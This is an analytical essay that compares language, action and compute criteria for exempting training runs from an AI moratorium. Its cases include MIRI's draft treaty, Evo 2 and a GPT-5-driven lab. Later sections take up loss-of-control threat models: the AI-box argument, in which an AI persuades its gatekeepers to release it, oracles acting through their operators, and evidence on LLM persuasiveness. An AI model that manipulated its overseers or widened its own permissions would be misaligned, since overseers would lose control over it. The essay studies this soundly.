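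The contrast is even greater when the action is simple. A system that can only open a dam's floodgate or leave it shut has one bit of choice:

| Action | Most choice, in bits | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Place a stone in a computer game of Go | 8.5 | Yes, by resetting the board |
| Save a 200-token email as a draft | 3,300 | Yes, by deleting it |
| Send the same email to a stranger | 3,300 | Not reliably |
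| Open a floodgate or leave it shut | 1 | No, the water has gone |

A rule based only on bits would exempt a floodgate controller first and a program that writes drafts last. Bits measure only how much choice a system has, so the action criterion needs a separate measure of how directly and irreversibly each action changes the world.

People who insure or supervise AI agents have started to write such measures. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), on insuring autonomous agents, gives each type of action a default weight for irreversibility: 0 for reading, 0.10 for writing to a file with a saved history, 0.80 for sending an email, 0.90 for completing a financial transaction and 1 for permanently deleting something. Companies are meant to adjust these defaults where backups or approval steps make an action easier to reverse. The weights are designed for insurance claims, and there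 is no reason to think a moratorium should use the same ones. But they show that officials could grade coupling one action at a time.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has a list of twelve classes of action that is closer to what a moratorium needs. On actions alone, the paper rates a fully autonomous agent that can only read as less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for someone to approve with one click. Changes to access and infrastructure, such as altering permissions, are near the top of the list. Creating further agents or giving another agent credentials ranks above them. All of these actions can increase what the system is able to do next. For loss of control, that is probably worse than sending money, because a system that can change its own permissions doesn't have a fixed action space.

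The command to run a program raises the same problem, because it is a single item on a list of permitted actions but covers everything the program could do. Stix and colleagues point out that a system with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its user's knowledge.

Monitoring is also less useful when an action is irreversible, because an alarm raised afterwards can't undo it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that if a harm is irreversible and larger than a bank can accept, the bank must prevent the action beforehand, either by never giving the agent permission or by sending the action through a separate process with its own authorisation.

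### From guidance to an exemption

None of these writers is drafting a moratorium. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues offer a theory of risk and a research plan. They also call for legislation and treaties, but to protect against people who misuse a Scientist AI or turn it into an agent. Bengio proposed the same kind of non-agentic system again in his 2026 talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want oversight proportional to what an agent can do, with basic controls for agents in closed simulations and much stricter ones for agents that control infrastructure. Stix and colleagues advise people deciding how to deploy a system, and the work on finance and insurance is for companies that already use agents.

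They therefore grade systems, while a moratorium has to permit or forbid training a model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools. The paper on financial stability likewise puts an agent that makes irreversible payments in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model. Both support the idea that actions matter, but they also mean that the moratorium's drafters cannot grade a model by its actions until somebody has specified them.

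The strongest version of the criterion would ask the developer to say so in advance. Combining the work on affordances, choice and coupling, a drafter could exempt a training run on four conditions:

1. Before training begins, the developer lists every action the finished system will be able to take.
2. The actions all have the same kind of effect, as moves in a game do.
3. People can undo or contain the effects.
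4. No action can give the system new connections, permissions or helpers.

A Go program easily meets all four conditions. The chemical plant controller fails the third, and any agent that can run arbitrary code fails the second and fourth. None of the conditions concerns language, so a developer could not obtain an exemption just by removing English from the training data.

The driverless car is a harder case. It meets the second and fourth conditions if it can only steer, accelerate and brake, but nobody can undo a fatal crash, so a strict reading of the third condition would forbid training one of the two narrow agents that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use as examples. The drafter could instead read that condition as a test for loss of control, asking whether people could always stop the system and keep the damage local. The car might then qualify, and crashes would remain a matter for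 traffic law. But this reading assumes that the car's software is no more intelligent than driving requires, and the four conditions do not limit intelligence.

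## The case for capping compute and exempting only named uses

A developer could meet all four conditions with a car whose software is far more intelligent than driving requires. Supporters of the compute criterion object to this because they see capability as the source of every later danger, since people can always connect a capable model to something new or train it further. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it to do catastrophic harm, even if it does none as it stands. On this view, governments should limit capability itself, which in practice means limiting training compute.

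MIRI's draft treaty works this out in most detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sort new training runs into three bands:

| Computation in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | The developer needs no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the code, data and expected FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
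| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal without an exemption |

After a model's first training run, developers usually adapt it to particular tasks through post-training. The draft sets a lower limit for post-training, 10²³ FLOP, and applies it to any further training of models older than the treaty. In mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could not stop people from using these models, but they could forbid large changes to them.

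Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. DeepSeek used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the 10²⁴ limit. The draft counts any process that adjusts an AI's parameters as training, regardless of the data used or what the system will control.

### Why count operations

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They limit the computation used in training instead, as "an available proxy". A developer can estimate it in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data, and inspectors can count chips.

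A numerical limit also leaves less room for legal dispute. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so they did not have to agree on which bombs were too destructive. The language and action criteria depend on phrases such as "natural language" and "the same kind of effect", which a good lawyer could interpret very loosely in favor of a profitable model. A limit in FLOP still needs a counting rule, because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. The draft uses either the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format or the raw total, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot make a run look smaller by changing the format.

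### What the exemptions cover

Article IV of the draft lets the international technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general judges safe. An exemption can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision or make approval the default in the middle band.

The exemption for named uses protects developers less than it seems to, because the uses are only examples and a company that builds self-driving cars has no right to an exemption. Under the November 2025 draft, the body "may authorize" one, but the United States and China can each veto it, so the developer has to wait for both to approve. An earlier version of *Article IV* instead required a two-thirds vote of the governing council. It also treated a run in the middle band as approved after 30 days without a response, unless officials asked for more time.

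Research gets firmer protection under Article VIII, which declares work on specific applications "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Its examples include drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. But this protection doesn't cover large training runs. A climate laboratory could freely study how to build a better model but would still need American and Chinese approval to train it with more than 10²² FLOP. The European Commission's example of a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be at the top of the approval band, and a slightly larger one would need an exemption. Under the draft, anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is also presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. In principle, a country could therefore face sanctions, or even military action as a last resort, for training a weather model.

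Some valuable scientific models are far too small to need approval. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and AlphaFold's at about a hundred-thousandth of that. This puts AlphaFold, at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at one fiftieth of the level where approval becomes necessary. The burden falls on larger projects. For example, a hospital that trained a large model on patients' scans would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the data and use only training techniques on an approved list.

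A good reason not to make the exemptions automatic is that a named use, such as "self-driving vehicles", describes what a network is for, not what it can do. Driving is nominally a narrow task, but Aguirre points out that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough. A company could argue in good faith that its cars need an enormous general model, and an automatic exemption would let the company train one. Leaving the decision to officials closes this loophole, but it lets lawyers argue over exemptions again and lets either government hold up the other's car industry.

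### Danger as a combination

Aguirre is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the 2023 open letter. He argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine three properties:

- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or people could easily make it able to.
- **Generality:** it has a wide scope, does things nobody specifically trained it to do and can learn new tasks.
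- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

A system that lacks autonomy, generality or intelligence is easier to manage. A self-driving car lacks generality, so Aguirre would leave it under the considerable regulation it already faces. A highly intelligent general model that only answers questions lacks autonomy, and a personal assistant with modest abilities lacks intelligence. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of other systems could claim a "safe harbor" and keep ordinary liability.

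He also proposes rules that become stricter with each property. A safety case is a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low:

| The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
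| All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Much stronger guarantees, including an off switch that nobody can remove |

Above these tiers, Aguirre would cap compute at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model. The training cap is 1,000 times MIRI's and has no exemptions for named uses. Only the caps forbid anything outright, since below them a developer could train a system with all three properties once officials had approved the plan. Aguirre calls compute a "somewhat blunt tool" because it is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He wants the caps to prevent superintelligence and relies on liability and regulation for less capable systems.

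The combined test has an important advantage over the action criterion, which is that a developer can't pass by leaving the tools disconnected until after training. The result depends on whether people could easily make the system autonomous. But this also makes it hard for a capable general model to pass. Aguirre concedes that pushing one property very far tends to increase the others, and that an extremely capable general model may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. He lists GPT-4 as lacking autonomy, although developers were already giving similar models web browsers and other tools. Narrowness is therefore probably a safer reason for an exemption than passivity.

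Generality is also hard to judge. Aguirre counts MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. Its developers would have to register it before training, but the developers of AlphaFold, which he considers intelligent but narrow, would not. Yet MuZero trains separately for each game, and its moves affect nothing outside the game.

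MIRI's draft could still borrow from this test. The draft requires a technical body to decide which large runs are safe but doesn't define "safe". That body could refuse an exemption to any model likely to be both general and highly intelligent, whatever its stated use. Officials would have to predict both properties before training, but only for the few developers who asked to exceed the cap.

### How small runs catch up

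A fixed limit on computation becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with the same amount. Scher and colleagues use a figure from a 2024 study, in which the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold. The research group Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, in its newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Scher later estimated about sixtyfold in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by tracking the model that reached each level of capability with the least computation.

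If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now will take 10²² after 2 / log₁₀ r years. Anyone with those sixteen chips could then train it in a week without telling anybody.

| Yearly fall | Where the figure comes from | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | The draft treaty | 4.2 |
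| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | Scher's later estimate | 1.1 |

Scher and colleagues chose their limits with the algorithms of mid-2025 in mind. Even if algorithmic efficiency only triples each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2026 would achieve about as much as one of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. OpenAI used roughly that larger amount to train gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the equivalent would be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

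All these rates are uncertain because developers often keep their training compute secret and the estimates depend on a small number of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead compares models with similar amounts of compute, and reports yearly gains ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its own capability scale.

A moratorium might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design used in almost all of today's language models. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If much of the progress depends on scale, small runs gain less than the averages suggest, and a cap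 would stop some of the gains from growing. However, Epoch AI notes that the paper extrapolates from these small experiments across five orders of magnitude.

Better training data weakens the cap by letting developers get more capability from the same compute, and Epoch AI thinks it may account for most of the progress in efficiency. One way to get better data is distillation from a larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with only 3% of the computation. Aguirre would count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total, but the draft treaty's definition of training would not, so the technical body would have to keep distillation off its list of approved techniques.

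Officials can lower the limit as algorithms improve, and the draft lets the director-general lower it immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous. But a lower limit covers more harmless models. After two years of threefold progress, officials would need a cap of about 10²³ FLOP to hold capability where it was, and the weather model would be nine times over that cap.

### Restricting research

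Scher and colleagues conclude that a treaty must also restrict research, although they consider this "normally a bad idea". If governments limited only computation, AI would keep improving through better algorithms. Article VIII covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. The technical body would divide this research into controlled research, which it monitors, and banned research, which nobody may fund, publish or teach.

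The transformer shows why supporters want this rule and why it would be hard to apply. The 2024 study estimates that it cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. But the Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 were working mainly on machine translation, which is a specific application. Under Article VIII, an official would have had to recognise that a better method for translation was also a better way to train almost any model. Officials would have to decide whether each new method for folding proteins or forecasting storms also advanced "general cognitive capabilities". The compute criterion therefore needs a rule with disputable wording, even though its supporters chose a number to avoid that kind of dispute.

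Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. But he notes that they could fail if researchers moved to countries that refuse to cooperate, or if governments hid their own programmes. Restrictions on human researchers also achieve less as AI systems do more of the research. The draft would leave existing models in use because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that those models could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Governments would have to reassess this for the models in use when the treaty began.

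## How the three criteria sort seven systems

The table below applies the most careful version of each criterion to seven kinds of system. The first criterion allows no language or code in training or output, the second consists of the four conditions on a system's actions, and the third uses the limits in MIRI's draft treaty, which requires approval above 10²² FLOP and an exemption above 10²⁴.

| System | Language criterion | Action criterion | Compute criterion |
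|---|---|---|---|
| Go or chess program | Exempt | Exempt | Free up to 10²² FLOP, then needs approval |
| Genome model (Evo 2) | Exempt, if species labels do not count as language | Exempt while it only writes sequences for people to read | Illegal without an exemption |
| Driverless car | Exempt only if the developer did not start from a language model | Exempt if people can always stop the cars and contain the damage | Needs approval above 10²² FLOP; driving is a named use, so an exemption is possible |
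| Robotic laboratory run by a language model | Not exempt | Arguable at first, but not exempt once it has internet access | Existing model stays legal; a new one is probably illegal |
| Question-answering model without tools | Not exempt | Doubtful, because readers can do anything with an answer | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Agent with network access | Not exempt | Not exempt | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP |
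| Agent trained in open-ended simulated worlds | Exempt if the worlds contain no text | Not exempt, because its actions have too many kinds of effect | Depends on size; no named use |

The three criteria agree on only two kinds of system. They all allow developers to train a small game program but not a large agent with network access.

### Game programs

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², arrangements of the board. Some of these are illegal, but the rest far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). The number of arrangements doesn't add to the program's action-space breadth, so the action criterion still exempts it. The language criterion also exempts it.

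The compute criterion might not exempt a chess program that learns by playing itself. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes "iterative self-play" in its definition of a training run, so the practice games seem to count as well as the adjustments to the network. If a program spends a billion operations on judging one position, looks at 1,000 positions before each move and plays 100 moves a game, each game takes 10¹⁴ operations. The run would reach 10²² FLOP after 100 million games, and the developer would then need American and Chinese approval to continue it.

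Games are not among the draft's named uses, so a larger run would depend on the director-general's power to exempt other safe activities. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad" and say it should not cover obviously safe software, such as spellcheck or image recognition. A chess program seems at least as safe. But the public would lose very little if one were stopped. Officials also have a good reason to look at a very large run, because its developer could use a better method of self-play to train something other than a chess program.

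### Genome models

The compute criterion leads to a more serious mistake with genome models. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a model that learned to predict the next letter of DNA from the genomes of bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Biologists can use it to estimate whether a mutation is harmful, including mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It can also write new sequences the length of a small bacterium's genome.

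The largest version has 40.3 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters, each of which is one token. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took

6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Brixi and colleagues give the same figure. The journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), rounds the data to 9 trillion letters, which gives 2.2 × 10²⁴. By either figure, the run was more than twice the draft's limit. The researchers did some of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, but this would not have lowered the count, because the draft uses the raw total whenever that is higher.

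They also trained two smaller versions, and the three versions fall into three different bands of the draft:

| Parameters | Letters of DNA | Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 1 trillion | 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | No approval needed |
| 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9.4 × 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese approval |
| 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal without an exemption |

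A cap would therefore leave biologists with the smaller models, which are worse at some tasks. For example, the largest version was better than the middle one at detecting damage to some small RNA genes. Its developers could ask for an exemption as medical technology, but a model that also generates yeast chromosome sequences is not obviously medical. ESM3, the protein model that Qureshi and colleagues want the EU to regulate, would have the same problem. Brixi and colleagues put its training at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over the limit.

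The language criterion should exempt Evo 2 easily, but its training data contained some words. In the last phase of training, the researchers added labels that give an organism's place in the tree of life, from its domain down to its species. The label for *E. coli* has about 125 characters, and in much of the bacterial data they inserted a label every 131,000 letters, so labels made up about 0.1% of that material. They trained Evo 2 to use the labels but not to write them. A few Latin names can't teach a model much about people, so a drafter would want to allow them. The drafter would then have to limit what a label may contain, or a developer could attach a page of English to every sequence and call it a label.

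The criterion "cannot produce natural language" also needs a careful definition. Brixi and colleagues used two other models to choose among Evo 2's DNA sequences until the predicted pattern of open and closed DNA in mouse cells spelled "EVO2" in Morse code. Evo 2 had not learned to write, because people chose the message and the other models selected the sequences. But any output that can vary enough can encode text, so the criterion has to be based on what a model can write without this kind of help.

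Evo 2 only gives its user a string of letters, which is the important fact under the action criterion. Somebody then has to manufacture the DNA and put it into a cell, which is slow and expensive for long sequences, as Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* explains. Many designs would probably fail at that point. When Evo 2 wrote ten genomes modelled on a very small bacterium, nearly 70% of the genes that software found in them resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for the previous Evo model. This doesn't show that a cell could live on any of the ten genomes.

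*From prompts to genomes* warns that a DNA sequence that looks realistic may not work as a genome, but it reports that genome models have already produced viable bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. People may be unable to recall a virus once it spreads. A careful drafter would therefore end a genome model's exemption if its developer connected it to a machine that makes DNA.

Even then, the danger would mostly be misuse or an accident, because a new virus would not help Evo 2 resist the people who run it. Brixi and colleagues were worried about misuse, so they left viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes people, animals and plants) out of the training data. When they tried to make Evo 2 write proteins from human viruses, the results were close to random. They caution that further training for a specific task could undo this protection.

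None of the three criteria deals with that problem. The language and action criteria exempt Evo 2, while the compute criterion stops the largest version because of its size, regardless of its data. Under that criterion, anyone could train the smallest version on any genomes without reporting it. Evo 2 is also public, and 10²² FLOP is enough to train the largest version on about 41 billion more DNA letters without approval. Governments would need separate biosecurity rules, such as checks on training data and on orders for synthetic DNA, whether or not they halted any training.

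### Driverless cars

A driverless car can kill someone, but people can usually stop a single car and keep the damage local, so it probably passes the action criterion. A fleet is harder to judge because the same network may drive thousands of cars, and the police could not block all of them if they stopped following instructions at once. The drafter should therefore require a way of stopping the cars that does not depend on the driving network. The developer's list of actions also has to include messages. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a Waymo car may contact remote staff for help in unusual situations. The car's action space is still narrow if it can only send a fixed signal that means "look at my cameras", but much broader if it can write any message to the staff.

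Under the language criterion, whether a self-driving car passes depends on how the developer made its software. A car whose network learned only from camera and radar recordings would pass, even though the recordings contain road signs. A car that runs on a language model adapted for driving would fail, but it could be safer. For example, it could understand a farmer's handwritten sign that reads "Bridge out, turn back", which the first car would see only as a piece of wood.

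The action criterion treats the two cars alike because both can only drive. This is also a weakness, because the car that reads the sign contains a language model, which somebody could copy and connect to a web browser. The other car's software would be useful for very little except driving.

The draft treaty also treats the two differently, perhaps unintentionally. Without an exemption, a developer who trains a driving network from scratch could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP, while one who adapts an existing language model could use only 10²³ for post-training. The finished cars might do exactly the same things.

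### A laboratory run by a language model

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, a general language model made by OpenAI, to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed experiments for the laboratory's robots. Its task was to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, in which chemists make a protein with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. The test protein glows green, so the robots could measure how much of it each mixture had produced.

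The experiment had six rounds. In each, GPT-5 proposed mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. Each plate had 384 wells and held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each. The laboratory ran 480 plates over six months.

The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 that another team had reported in 2025, and it produced 27% more protein per litre. However, not all of the improvement can be credited to GPT-5. The results improved sharply in the fourth round, just after Ginkgo's staff switched to a better DNA template and improved the bacterial extract. They had also given GPT-5 the other team's paper. The experiment had no comparison that would separate the effects of these changes from GPT-5's contribution.

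The number of mixtures is uncertain too. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 unique mixtures, although their figures for the six rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* gives more than 36,000. Since 480 plates with 78 mixtures each would hold 37,440, OpenAI's figure may include repeats of the same mixture.

People did much of the remaining work. They prepared the chemicals, loaded and unloaded the machines, fixed stock solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately, and retested some of the best recipes by hand in small tubes.

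In the first three rounds, GPT-5 had few ways to act. It had to describe each plate in a fixed electronic form, and software rejected any design that broke the rules on layout, volumes or permitted ingredients. The robots' mixing could not be undone, but each well held only 20 microlitres, less than a drop of water, and staff could throw the plate away. So although GPT-5 is a general language model, its actions in these rounds seem to have been listed in advance, similar in kind and easy to contain, as the action criterion requires.

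The criterion also forbids actions that bring new permissions, and GPT-5 less clearly meets this part. It also wrote laboratory notes that suggested new ingredients. Staff asked it to rank its suggestions, bought the ones they could find and added them to the permitted list, so the system's own output led people to widen its action space. They had sensible reasons and the chemicals were ordinary, but a drafter who read only the electronic form would have missed this route to new permissions.

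Before the fourth round, staff gave GPT-5 a computer, data analysis software and internet access, which let it read papers online. Smith and colleagues think the extra tools and data contributed to the improvement. The laboratory no longer met the action criterion, because a computer with an internet connection can have many kinds of effects. Nobody had retrained the model or changed its task, but an exemption granted in the project's first month would have stopped being justified before the project ended. Commercial laboratories will usually have good reasons to make this sort of change.

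The language criterion is safer here. It rules out the model from the start because GPT-5 learned from text, whatever form the laboratory has it fill in. The compute criterion would probably rule out any successor too, because even gpt-oss-120B was over the cap and a better general model for laboratory work is likely to be as well. The draft would still leave GPT-5 itself in use, so the laboratory could continue with its plates.

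### General models that do specialist science

Supporters of the language criterion can argue that their exemption protects science, since models of proteins, genomes and the weather don't need language. This argument is weaker if general models can do the same work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported in November 2026 that the company's general models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

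The numbers come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Phoenix. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then turned the shapes into sequences and chose which ones to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported 19%. The comparison is rough because the rates come from separate studies, and GPT-6.2's rate also depended on specialised models.

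GPT-6 did better when it redesigned proteins that already worked. It rewrote the target-binding parts of six nanobodies (very small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound. In a computer test that involved designing proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet checked those designs in a laboratory.

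A training moratorium that exempted only language-free models would protect less science than it would have a few years ago, and developers of general models could reasonably ask for an exemption on the same grounds. But specialised models still did part of the work in OpenAI's experiment. GPT-6 would also remain in use under a moratorium, so biologists would lose only its successors.

### The other three systems

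**A question-answering model without tools** fails the language criterion because it learned from text. The action criterion gives no clear result. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that makes them, and the one that only recommends is less dangerous. But a question-answering model's advice could lead a reader to do almost anything, so an exemption would depend on how persuasive the model is.

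**An agent with network access** fails the language criterion for the same reason. It also fails the action criterion, because it can send messages, move money, run programs and obtain new accounts. Under the draft treaty, a developer could train a new agent of this kind only in a small training run.

**An agent trained in open-ended simulated worlds** passes the language criterion if the worlds and its instructions contain no text. Its actions affect nothing real during training, so its real-world coupling is weak. But it learns to build, trade, explore and use tools in thousands of different worlds, which gives it a broad action space, and some of those skills might transfer to the real world. It fails the action criterion because of that breadth, which is the safer result.

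### Published profiles as a check

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four actual systems from 0 to 5 on each of their four dimensions, which gives a useful outside check:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

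AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy because it chooses its own moves, although people start and end the games. It gets 2 for goal complexity because it has a single goal that takes a long sequence of moves to reach. The Waymo car gets 4 for both because it drives itself under most conditions and has to balance safety, speed and comfort while it plans a route.

Adding up the scores would rank the car highest, with 14, above Claude with tools, with 13. For loss of control, that order is wrong, and ranking by efficacy alone produces the same error. Ranking by autonomy alone is no better, because it puts AlphaGo level with Claude and above ChatGPT-3.5.

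Efficacy and generality are more informative. An exemption for systems with an efficacy of 2 or less would cover AlphaGo and the chatbot but not the car or Claude, roughly as a strict action criterion would. An exemption for systems with a generality of 2 or less would cover AlphaGo and the car but neither language model. The language criterion gives the same result, as long as the car's developer did not start from a language model.

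For loss of control, the cut-off based on generality looks better, because it exempts the car and stops the general models. This supports the language criterion only indirectly. In the table, both general systems use language and neither narrow one does, so the language criterion could be right about all four just because it picks out the general ones. The agent from the simulated worlds could be general without having learned any language, so scoring it would separate the effect of language from that of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not score a system like it.

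## Whether a narrow set of actions holds back a capable system

Critics of exempting question-answering models without tools argue that a capable enough system could persuade its readers to carry out physical tasks for it or use their passwords and bank accounts on its behalf. If the critics are right, a lack of tools isn't enough to make a general model safe to exempt.

### The AI-box argument

Yudkowsky set out this objection in 2002 as a dialogue. One person proposes sealing an AI in hardware that lets it communicate only with its programmers, who would release it once they were convinced it was safe. The other replies that an AI far more intelligent than people would persuade them to let it out, however good the hardware, because "[h]umans are not secure". The first person can't imagine any message that would do this, so the two agree to test this.

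Yudkowsky ran the test himself and played the AI. Another person, the gatekeeper, had to talk to him on a private chat channel for at least two hours and could win just by refusing to release the AI. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first test, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, that July. He could not offer real money for his release, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words did not count. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky won both tests but lost two of three later ones.

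Five games between people show very little about a superhuman AI, and Yudkowsky calls such results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players keep their conversations secret, so nobody else can judge why a gatekeeper gave in. Yudkowsky's suggested rules also let one person decide alone whether to release the AI, but a real laboratory could require five people to agree.

But the rules also make the AI's task harder, because the AI loses unless the gatekeeper decides to let it out, even if the gatekeeper has accepted a blueprint for a machine that would obviously free it. Outside the game, an AI would not need anyone to open the box if people were willing to build what it designed.

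### Oracles and their operators

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracles, their term for AIs that act only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) discusses their argument that isolating an oracle guarantees little if its goals conflict with those of its users. Even without such a conflict, an oracle can change events because people act on its predictions.

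Bengio, Cohen and colleagues count affordances among the three things a dangerous agent needs, but they similarly concede that a system in a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) keeps some affordances through the people who operate it. So the dispute is more about how much a system could achieve through its operators than about whether it could act through them at all.

### How well AI systems persuade people

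Language models are already better at persuasion than most people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 of the 1,242 people recruited online took a ten-question quiz that paid for correct answers. Some worked alone, while the others chatted with either a human persuader, who earned money for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers told the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

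When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. When the answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. People working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so Claude seems to have misled quiz takers on about 15 in 100 of the questions where it argued for a wrong answer.

Claude started the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each further question. Quiz takers who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were much less likely to follow Claude afterwards. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, though it was better at arguing for wrong answers. Other studies also conflict, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*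 (2025) attributes much of the variation to context.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger human opponents, including four world debating champions. Across four experiments, AI models and human persuaders held text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

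| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

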